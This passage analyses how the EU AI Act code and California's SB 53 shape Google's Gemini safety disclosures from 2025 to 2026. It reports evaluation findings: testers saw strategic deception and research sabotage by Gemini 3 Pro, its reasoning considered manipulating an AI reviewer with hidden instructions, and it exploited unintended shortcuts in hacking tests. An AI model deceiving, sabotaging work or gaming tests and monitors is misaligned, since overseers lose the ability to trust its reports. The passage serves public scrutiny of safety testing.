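The code requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, called the "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro could qualify under the first option, even though Google did not have to submit a Model Report for it to the AI Office at release.

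A new model counts as similarly safe for a particular risk if three conditions hold. First, the company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause that kind of harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, for example in safeguards or architecture, that would materially increase the risk. The company judges each risk separately, so a model can count as similarly safe on CBRN weapons but not on cyberattacks.

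For risks where the model qualifies, the company does not have to arrange independent outside tests before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still give the AI Office a Model Report showing that both the reference model and the new model meet the conditions. For other models, the company must publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, but the code sets no date for this.

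The case for this clause is strongest when a company develops several models side by side. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, gives the example that if Anthropic trained three models of different sizes and showed that the largest, Opus, was safe, it could rely on that work for a smaller one with similar safeguards. Repeating every test on the smaller model would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

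The argument is weaker for a series of upgrades. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, and the company initially decides whether a gain is small enough to disregard. The code does not clearly prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one, so small gains could add up over several releases without new outside tests. The AI Office can check for this because it receives the company's reasoning, but the public may not have a summary to check.

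### California's transparency report

SB 53 covers fewer models than the EU rules. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold for systemic risk. This total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer could therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

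A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Google's revenue is far above that. Outsiders can check a company's revenue more easily than the computing power used to train a particular model, so they may not know whether SB 53 applies to a smaller Gemini model. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether people outside the company can verify them.

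All frontier developers must include seven basic items in their transparency reports: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
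- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework.

Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition has no separate category for harmful manipulation, whereas the EU code does. A model that only advises a human hacker also seems to fall outside the definition, although much of Google's cyber testing covers that kind of help.

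These requirements leave the developer considerable freedom. It must summarise only the assessments it carried out under its own framework, and it can describe the extent of outside testing without naming the testers, although the lawmakers who wrote to Google in August 2025 wanted the names. SB 53 also does not require the test questions, the scores needed to reach a threshold or the detailed argument that the AI Office receives. A short model card could satisfy the law if it covered every required item. The law explicitly allows developers to put the required information in a model card or another larger document, and encourages them to publish more.

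### Deployment and substantial modification in California

The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. As in the EU, the definition has no exception for previews and no minimum number of users. Unlike the EU definition, it does not refer to a particular market, so a developer cannot assume that launching outside California gives it more time. Californian law has no equivalent of the EU's 15-day delay.

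Giving a third party access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This exception clearly covers outside safety testers. A company might also be tempted to describe an early public release as an evaluation, much as Google defended the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment. That argument might work for a small trial in which participants agree to report problems, but it would be weak for a model in an app with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom just want to use it.

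If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a report on the day it released the model, and the 22-day wait for a model card would have broken the law. The April card would not have complied even if Google had published it on time, because it lacked the severe-risk results.

The same deadline applies to a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but SB 53 does not define the term. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough to require a report, and it must follow that framework. It can change these criteria, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define a "material modification" of a framework either.

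A developer knows how its models change, so it can choose a more suitable test than a legislature could. But it also has an interest in setting a high threshold, because that means fewer reports. SB 53 makes the test public, so critics can compare it with the company's releases, but the law sets no minimum standard for it.

### One release under both laws

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the EU code trains an entirely new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It opens the model to 50 business customers, some of them in the EU, on a Monday in 2027 (day 0). It releases the same version to everyone on day 14 and makes a minor update on day 90.

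| Day | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: limited access | Finish the risk assessment, have the model documentation ready and publish the training summary. Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report if it qualifies for the delay. | Publish the full transparency report. |
| 14: general release | Nothing new, unless wider use materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. | Nothing new, because the model has not changed. |
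| 90: minor update | Update the model documentation where needed. Update the Model Report first if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. | Publish a new report only if the update is substantial under the developer's own framework. |

If the developer uses the full EU delay, its complete Model Report is due on day 21, assuming no public holidays. The general public would have had the model for a week before the AI Office received the test results. The report California requires would have been online since day 0.

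If none of the first 50 users is in the EU, the Model Report is due on day 14 instead, while the Californian deadline stays at day 0. If all 50 are recruited testers whose main task is to evaluate the model, both reports are due on day 14.

Calling an update on day 90 "minor" does not settle whether it requires a new report. An update that corrects the model's grammar would normally require no new report under either law. If the developer left the model unchanged but let it run code on its own, the developer might have to reassess the risk of cyberattacks and update the Model Report before release in the EU. In California, the same change would require a new report only if the developer's framework treated new tools as a substantial modification.

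Even if the day 90 update needs no immediate report in the EU, the six-month deadline falls at about day 180. The developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report by then if the model is still among the developer's most capable and the update changed the model's capabilities at all. The exceptions are if the developer is about to release a more capable model or if the updated model counts as similarly safe. SB 53 has no such periodic deadline, so the transparency report from day 0 could remain the only one until the developer substantially modifies the model.

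## November 2025: the Gemini 3 Pro model card and framework report

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users by then, according to Fortune (2025). Google published the model card and the severe-risk results on release day, rather than weeks later as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's index dates the card 18 November. The framework report gives only the month, but the technology site The Stack linked to the report and quoted it in an article on the launch.

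Google opened the model to all users of the app at once, as well as to developers and businesses. The Stack described this as general availability, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers a smaller model, calls the version Google tested "Gemini 3 Pro Preview". In the spring, Google had given a model's early status as a reason to publish documentation later, but it did not give that reason in November.

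The EU duties had applied for three and a half months, so Google had to give the AI Office a Model Report once it offered Gemini 3 Pro in the EU. SB 53 would not take effect for another six weeks. The public framework report is separate from the EU Model Report, and neither law clearly required Google to publish it.

Google held back the slower Deep Think mode at release. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, its launch post, said safety testers would get the mode before paying subscribers did. The card now states, without giving figures, that test results in this mode were "consistent with" those for the standard model. The Stack reported on release day that testing was still under way, so Google probably added that sentence later. If so, it changed the card without changing its date in the index.

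In the 25-page framework report, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical capability levels. The model crossed one alert threshold, for cyberattacks.

### Cyberattacks

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises in Google's hacking tests, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts examined the records and counted both, because they decided the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

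The jump from 6 to 11 may overstate the improvement. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search, and warned against strict comparisons with older models. It also said newer models had more attempts, but its figures show 75 for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra attempts cannot explain the gain between those two models. The extra tools might explain part of it.

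Gemini 3 Pro had solved almost all of the old exercises, so Google based its verdict on 13 new ones. Each simulates a complete attack, in which the model might have to scout a network, break into one machine, map the systems behind it and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the critical level is about models helping human attackers. A model that completed four stages of an attack and failed the fifth would score zero, yet a person might be able to complete the fifth. Google did not report how far the model got in each exercise. It called the results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more.

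Google had also changed the critical level. Version 3.0 of the framework replaced the tenfold cut in the cost of an attack with added expected harm "at severe scale", but gave no figure for this. To interpret the test results, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It asked one or two specialists on each attack to estimate what every phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of the work AI could take over. The report describes this method but leaves out the estimates.

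Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but still had more difficulty with hard ones. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Gemini 3*, thought the shortcuts were a reason for more concern, since the model had in effect hacked two of the hacking tests. Zvi also objected that Google had answered a high score on the old test with a low score on a new test that readers could not see. Google did need a harder test by then, but the second objection stands, because readers had only a single score of zero by which to judge the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with results at three levels of difficulty for Gemini 2.5.

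### Harmful manipulation

Google had added manipulation to the framework in September, and the Deep Think card had not covered it. To test whether the model could change people's minds, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The rest read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google compared participants' opinions before and after, and checked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

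Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models and said the results were not near the alert threshold.

Google reported the effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change in one group with the odds in another. As Zvi pointed out, readers cannot tell how large the effect was without knowing how many people changed their minds after reading the flashcards. An odds ratio of 3.5, close to two of the figures Zvi quotes, could mean a rise from 1% to about 3%, or from 50% to 78%. Zvi also argued that a study that finds no significant difference between two models may have too few participants. The chatbot also differed from the flashcards in several ways, so the study cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion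 in conversation.

Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help someone reach a decision. It gave no rates for either model, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was. Google said it had seen no evidence that the increase made the model more effective at manipulation, which is consistent with the study of participants.

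The outside testers in this domain sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. Their results show how readily the model produces harmful material, but not whether it can persuade anyone, which is what the critical level is about.

### AI research, stealth and deception

For AI research, Google used the same five RE-Bench tasks as before, with 16 attempts of two hours each. It counted the best attempt on four tasks and the average on the fifth, where the model had no access to its own scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Google concluded that the combined score was "substantially below" the alert threshold.

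Google published neither the combined score nor the threshold. In August it had reported an average of 0.96 for Deep Think, where 1 is the score of a human expert's solution. If two of the five scores then doubled and the others barely changed, Gemini 3 Pro's average was probably above 1. The threshold must be higher than that average, but readers cannot tell by how much.

Google used the same result to rule out that the model had reached the critical level for speeding up AI progress. It argued that a model with low scores on this narrow set of tasks was unlikely to accelerate the whole field. That argument is weaker if the model already matches the human solutions on average. Google might have better evidence internally. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allows Google to consider how much AI is speeding up its own research, but the report includes no such information.

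The model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, the same scores as Deep Think.

The outside testers reported more worrying results, finding that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not reliably complete complicated sabotage. They also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google did not describe those circumstances or say how often the deception occurred. Its own experts accepted that users might sometimes encounter this behaviour, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth. Zvi replied that even rare and clumsy deception can do practical harm to people who rely on a model's work. This does not contradict Google's assessment, which covered only severe harm.

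Google was more open about the model's awareness of being in an artificial setting, and printed passages of its written reasoning that showed this in an appendix. During one stealth challenge, the reasoning included the idea that the reviewer might be another AI system, which could be manipulated with hidden instructions. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform to appear less dangerous. Google checked for this and found no examples.

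### CBRN tests

Google began with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a set about cloning DNA, but showed no significant change on a set about solving problems in virology laboratories. Its answers to open questions were generally accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that someone with low to medium resources would need.

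Experts then worked through attack scenarios for all four kinds of weapon, stage by stage, and compared the model's help with a summary of what a web search would provide. They found that the model mainly saved time. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable, but not new.

Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, the only outside group it named as having run a study for the report. The trial compared novices doing real laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, against novices who had only the internet. Such a trial can show whether a model's answers improve people's practical skill, which question-and-answer tests cannot. But Google did not give the results, and the trial did not include Gemini 3 Pro.

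Outside testers reached conclusions similar to Google's. On chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes hindered them. Those who tested for radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels.

### The revised CBRN finding

In November Google announced that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the CBRN critical level, which had been in doubt since August. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the lower alert threshold, which Deep Think had crossed.

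| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework version | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Definition of the critical level | Significantly assists an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Experts' view of the model | Substantially more helpful than web searches for some parts of an attack | Minimal help beyond the web, mostly by saving time |
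| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
| Critical level | Google could not rule it out | Not reached |

The old definition concerned what an attacker would be able to do, while the new one concerns expected harm, which also depends on how likely people are to attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how many people they would hurt. A model could therefore make an attacker noticeably more capable and still fall short of the new level if success remained very unlikely. But the new definition is broader in one respect, because it also covers attackers with medium resources.

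Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained the change in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict controls. In the framework report, Google added that its new approach was to assess real-world harm instead of capability in isolation. This aim is reasonable because an attacker needs more than knowledge of a weapon, and a threshold that every model with enough knowledge crosses would soon stop being useful.

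The model, the tests and the definition all changed at once, which makes the results hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro may give attackers less help than Deep Think did, although it scored higher on some of the biology questions. The experts may have compared it with a stronger web baseline. Or Google may have changed the definition so that neither model meets it. Google did not publish its further analysis of Deep Think or state which definition it had used to clear that model. If Google had also judged Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition, readers could have seen how much of the improvement came from the new one.

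Zvi suspected that Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by working in a laboratory. He accepted that this might be an adequate barrier for now, but doubted that Google would notice in time if it disappeared. Despite the new finding, Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

### What the card added

The Gemini 3 Pro model card is eight pages long. Google DeepMind says in the card that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, and that the additions should help developers build on the model responsibly. Most of the additions correspond to entries in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the EU's standard form for documenting models. The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model.

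| Item | Google's entry in the card | Recipients under the EU form |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Not a modification of an earlier model | Regulators and companies |
| Data sources | Six categories | Regulators and companies |
| Distribution channels | Six, including the Gemini app and Google's cloud service | Regulators and companies |
| Systems that should not include the model | Those that break the law, undermine security, or produce harmful or misleading content | Regulators and companies |
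| Required hardware and software | None | Companies only |
| Computing power, energy and time used for training | No entry | Regulators only |

The entry on data sources matches the EU form most closely. In the Deep Think card, Google had described the kinds of material it used, such as web documents, code and images, but said little about how it obtained them. The *Google Transparency Report*, an assessment by the Stanford research centre CRFM, had given Google zero for disclosing how it acquires data when the company used almost the same words. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google lists public datasets, data from web crawlers, licensed data, data from users of its products, synthetic data made by AI, and other data from its business or staff. Each of the EU form's six tick boxes for data sources has a counterpart in this list. Google still does not say how much data came from each source or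 name any datasets.

The hardware entry also suggests that Google was following the EU form, which has boxes for hardware and software requirements. People reach Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so Google had little practical reason to write that no particular hardware or software was required.

Google therefore probably wrote the card with the form in mind, but this is an inference, since the card does not mention the form. Google's stated aim of helping developers is also one of the form's purposes. The EU did not require Google to publish this information. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages signatories to consider doing so.

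The card does not fully match the form. The form has an entry for the model's size range, intended for companies as well as national authorities, but the card does not give the range. Google may provide it elsewhere. The card also does not list the languages the model supports, which SB 53 would require developers to publish from January.

Google's reporting on everyday harms changed less, and again gave only differences from an older model. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, rule violations fell by 10.4 percentage points on text prompts and rose by 3.1 points on image prompts. Google again attributed the worse results overwhelmingly to false alarms or minor violations. Neither new document gives absolute rates like those in the Gemini 2.5 technical report.

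### Wording shared with the EU code

In the framework report, Google wrote that it had checked whether outside tests revealed any deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". "Systemic risk" is a term from the AI Act that Google had not used in the Deep Think card. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to carry out a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" before a model reaches the market.

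Other parts of Google's text follow the code just as closely. The code requires a company to identify risks, analyse them and determine whether they are acceptable. Google described the same sequence in version 3.0 of its framework, and both texts refer to "risk acceptance criteria". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that its verdicts include a "safety margin" for uncertainty. The code also requires signatories to explain their safety margin to the AI Office.

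The code also covers changes in how easily people can follow a model's written reasoning, which may be why Google included an addendum on it. Google reported that 99.98% of the samples it checked were comprehensible, and that it mostly did not reward or penalise the model for the content of its reasoning during training. But Google might have included the addendum anyway, since many safety researchers were worried about losing readable reasoning in 2025 and it cited some of their work.

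Google probably drew on the code when writing these passages, and may have reused text from its EU Model Report. The shared wording does not show why Google published the report, or why it did so on release day. Google had already published such results on release day for Deep Think, before the EU duties began, and had faced months of criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What readers could not check

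In the framework report, Google referred to outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers could not tell even how many groups had taken part in each test. Its launch announcement did name Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the UK AI Security Institute, according to TechRound. This was an improvement on the spring, when the names took five months to emerge, but Google still did not attribute any finding to a particular group. A commenter on Zvi's post pointed out that known testers could confirm the basic facts in Google's account, even if their full reports took longer.

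Google published no score for any of the alert thresholds, so readers could not check its verdicts that the model was "substantially below" one threshold and not near another, however much detail it gave about the tests. On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind promises "full results" in reports of this kind, but several of the missing figures would ordinarily count as results. Secrecy about CBRN thresholds may be justified, but it is much harder to see how publishing a threshold for RE-Bench, a public set of tasks, could help anyone cause harm.

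Google disclosed less about its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro than it had in the Deep Think card. It listed measures that its protections "may include", such as filters on users' questions, and did not mention monitoring of accounts. This was partly because the model had reached no critical level and so needed no safety case. But Google also claimed that its safeguards against cyberattacks "substantially reduce the risk posed", without giving results from its attempts to break them. In the card, it named jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) as one of the model's two main risks.

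Google also tested different versions of the model. The cyber, manipulation and RE-Bench results are for the final version, but Google ran its full set of CBRN tests, the stealth and situational awareness tests, and all outside tests on a "similar earlier version". It said that general capability tests had shown no material change between the two, and that limited extra CBRN tests gave no reason to repeat the full set, but it published neither set of results. The practice is defensible, because thorough tests take weeks and companies often have to start them before a model is finished. Publishing the comparison between the two versions would have let readers judge whether it was safe in this case.

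### Reactions to the documents

Zvi called the framework report "highly frustrating to read" and considered Google's reporting on everyday harms significantly worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. He suspected that Google had left out figures because they looked bad, which is possible but hard to establish from their absence. He still did not believe that Gemini 3 Pro posed a severe risk or that Google had been wrong to release it.

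Other critics focused on the model. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, said Gemini did worse than the GPT, Claude and Grok models on jailbreaks, help with biological weapons and deception, among other measures. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* likewise placed Gemini 3 Pro behind its rivals in safety, though it called the model the strongest on nearly all general benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety publishes the newsletter, so the two assessments are not independent.

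Google had called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet. That claim and Hendrycks's can both be correct, because Google was comparing Gemini 3 with its own earlier models, while Hendrycks was comparing it with competitors' models. Google does not appear to have answered the criticisms directly. In a December post about its work with the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3, but did not say what each had found.

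## December 2025 to September 2026: Gemini 3 updates assessed by reference to earlier models

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Google released six main updates to the Gemini 3 series: one Pro model and five Flash models, which are smaller, cheaper and faster. Google published a model card for each, but it reported results from a full set of severe-risk tests for only two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For the other four, it argued that an earlier model's results also covered the new one.

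| Model | Release | Model card | Basis for the severe-risk verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | December 2025 | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | February 2026 | Its own full tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | May 2026, online by the 22nd | Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | July 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests |
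| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Its own full tests |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The first three release dates come from *Gemini 3 Flash* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, two entries in the AI model database of the research group Epoch AI. Doshi (2026) announced the fourth model on 21 July in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*.

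Most of the cards give only the month of publication, so they do not show whether Google published them on release day. Google did publish the last two, for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, on release day. The browser company Tabbit's copy of the first, *Google DeepMind Gemini 3.7 Flash Model Card* (2026), is dated 13 August, and Google linked to the card in its launch post. Google DeepMind's index dates the 3.8 Flash card 2 September, the day on which *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (Constantin, 2026) reported the release.

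According to *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026), Google first released Gemini 3.1 Pro to developers as a preview and published its model card in the same month. Google had also published Gemini 3 Pro's card before general availability.

### How one model's tests can cover the next

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains why Google does not retest every model. Google relies on a "safety buffer", the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical capability levels, to cover the models it develops between regular rounds of tests. It tests sooner if it detects a significant jump in capability.

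Suppose the critical level in some domain corresponds to a score of 100 and the alert threshold to 70, and that models gain at most 20 points between rounds of testing. If the tested model scores 69, its successors should reach no more than 89 before Google tests again. The argument fails if progress speeds up and the successors gain 35 points, because they could reach 104. It also fails if the tested model scores 85, because a gain of 20 points would take a successor to 105.

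The buffer must cover all the progress since the last full test, so several small updates can use it up as easily as one large one. Google's cards do not give the thresholds, the rate of progress the buffer allows for or the time between regular tests, so readers cannot check whether the buffer is wide enough.

Once a model crosses an alert threshold, the buffer no longer covers its successors. Gemini models had been past the alert threshold for cyberattacks since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

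In its model cards for Flash models, Google uses a simpler argument, that the new model is no more capable than one it has already tested. In December 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", so it could rely on the Gemini 3 Pro results. Flash scores only slightly lower than Pro on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (152 against 153), and slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles (34% against 31%). Still, if the tested model was well below a critical level, a nearly equal model is unlikely to reach it.

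For 3.5 Flash and later models, Google wrote that the new model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the Frontier Safety Framework covers, instead of writing, as it had before, that the new model was less capable. The newer claim is harder to establish, because a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at one dangerous task.

### The Deep Think upgrade of February 2026

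In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power, without publishing any safety results. It released the new version to Google AI Ultra subscribers and to selected researchers, engineers and companies. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, publicly asked whether Google had really released the upgrade without a safety document.

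According to Zvi, Google corrected an initial statement to say that the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share the results shortly. It published them in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which accompanied a release on 19 February. People had therefore been using the upgraded mode for days, but less than three weeks, before they could read anything about its risks.

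Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already build a system around an existing model that went well beyond Deep Think. He argued that companies should test each model with a lot of computing power from the start, in which case releasing a mode like Deep Think would change little. Zvi replied that if outsiders could match Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro as part of such a system when it first came out, and if they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests.

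Both arguments assumed that Google had only changed how an existing model ran. But the upgraded Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released. Swagath likewise describes the upgrade as the technical foundation for 3.1 Pro. So Google had given outsiders a new model under an old name, which Brown's defence does not cover.

Google DeepMind published its cyberattack results only after releasing Deep Think, so the first users did not have them. It found that Deep Think performed considerably worse than the standard mode after accounting for the cost of the extra computing, and that even a large computing budget did not reveal greater capability. The release therefore probably added little cyber risk.

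### Gemini 3.1 Pro's full evaluation, published as a table

Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode, and concluded that it had reached no critical capability level. It published the results as a table at the end of the model card, with a short paragraph for each domain:

- **CBRN weapons:** The model could give highly accurate and usable information, but its instructions for critical stages were not new, complete or detailed enough to reach the critical level. It stayed below the alert threshold.
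- **Cyberattacks:** The model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and, like it, was past the alert threshold.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The largest effect on people's beliefs, compared with material that did not involve AI, was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.
- **AI research:** The model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, against 1 for the human solutions. In one task, it cut the running time of a program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.
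- **Stealth and situational awareness:** The model was about as good at stealth as Gemini 3 Pro. It almost always solved three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently, but it was erratic on the rest.

In the AI research entry, Google also disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench, a figure missing from the November framework report. That model had therefore already matched the human solutions overall. The average then rose by more than a fifth in three months, to 1.27. Google said that this was still below the alert threshold, but not by how much.

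Zvi was glad Google had run the tests and thought the summary was far better than nothing. He still called the lack of detail "rather unacceptable" and a very poor precedent, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was a real candidate for the most capable model available.

The objection is strongest on cyberattacks. Google reported that the model had become more capable in the one domain where it was already past the alert threshold. But Google did not report how many hacking exercises the model had solved, as it had for Gemini 3 Pro in November, or how far the model got in the new ones. The card also does not mention outside testers of severe risks. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the role of such testers for any model the law covers. The objection is weaker on AI research, because the card contains a clearer result than the 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro.

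For more details, Google referred readers to that same report. It explains how Google runs many of the tests, but it was published three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so it does not include that model's results. On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page about the framework still listed a safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. For 3.1 Pro, Google had published a summary but not the full results that the page promises.

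### Did Gemini 3.5 Flash launch without a card?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) was online by 22 May, three days after the model's release. A link in the card contains a timestamp from 15 May, which suggests that someone at Google was preparing the card before the launch. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article about the launch, states that Google published no safety card for the model and gave no date for one, which may have been true when its author checked.

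The newsletter's writer may also have overlooked a card that was already online. He or she complained that Google had not disclosed "Preparedness Framework classifications", but the Preparedness Framework belongs to OpenAI. Someone looking for an OpenAI-style document could easily miss a seven-page model card on a different website from the launch post. The surviving evidence does not show whether the card appeared on 19 May or up to three days later. Either way, the gap was much shorter than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

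The card contains little about severe risks. Google wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but was no more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains relevant to those risks. It also wrote that the model stayed below the critical level for cyberattacks in extra tests, but gave no results from them.

According to *Model Drop*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. It had not been released by September, and Constantin noted that Google had not updated the Pro line since early 2026. The delay helps to explain why Google kept relying on the February tests, since a new Pro model would probably have had its own full evaluation, which the next Flash models could then have relied on.

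### From the Gemini 3.6 Flash card back to November 2025

A reader who wants to know how Google assessed Gemini 3.6 Flash for severe risks has to follow a chain of three documents:

1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model's own card, has two paragraphs on the subject. Google states that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no critical level, that 3.6 Flash is not materially more capable in the framework's domains, and that extra tests placed it below the critical level for cyberattacks. For more information, it refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.
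2. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card of February 2026 has the table of results for that model. For more details, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report.
3. The Gemini 3 Pro framework report of November 2025 describes tests of a model two steps removed from 3.6 Flash and eight months older.

None of these documents contains a severe-risk test score for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The cyber tests are the only ones Google said it had run specifically on this model, and it reported only their conclusion.

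The chain of references to earlier models also spans a change in Google's rules. Google introduced tracked capability levels in April 2026, after it had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new rules applied to 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but the evaluation of 3.1 Pro could not have used them. This matters little for the stealth level, because Google had tested 3.1 Pro against an almost identical level under the old rules. But the tracked level for CBRN weapons was new, and neither Flash model card reports whether the model reached it.

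Other parts of the cards form even longer chains. To learn about the training data for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go from its card to those for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3 Pro, and only the last has a description. This saves repetition when models share their training data, but these models do not share all of it. Gemini 3.6 Flash has information about the world up to March 2026, its knowledge cutoff, so Google must have added data that did not exist when it wrote the Gemini 3 Pro card. The six categories of data in that card may still be accurate, but readers have no way to learn what the newer data was.

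### Was there really no material increase?

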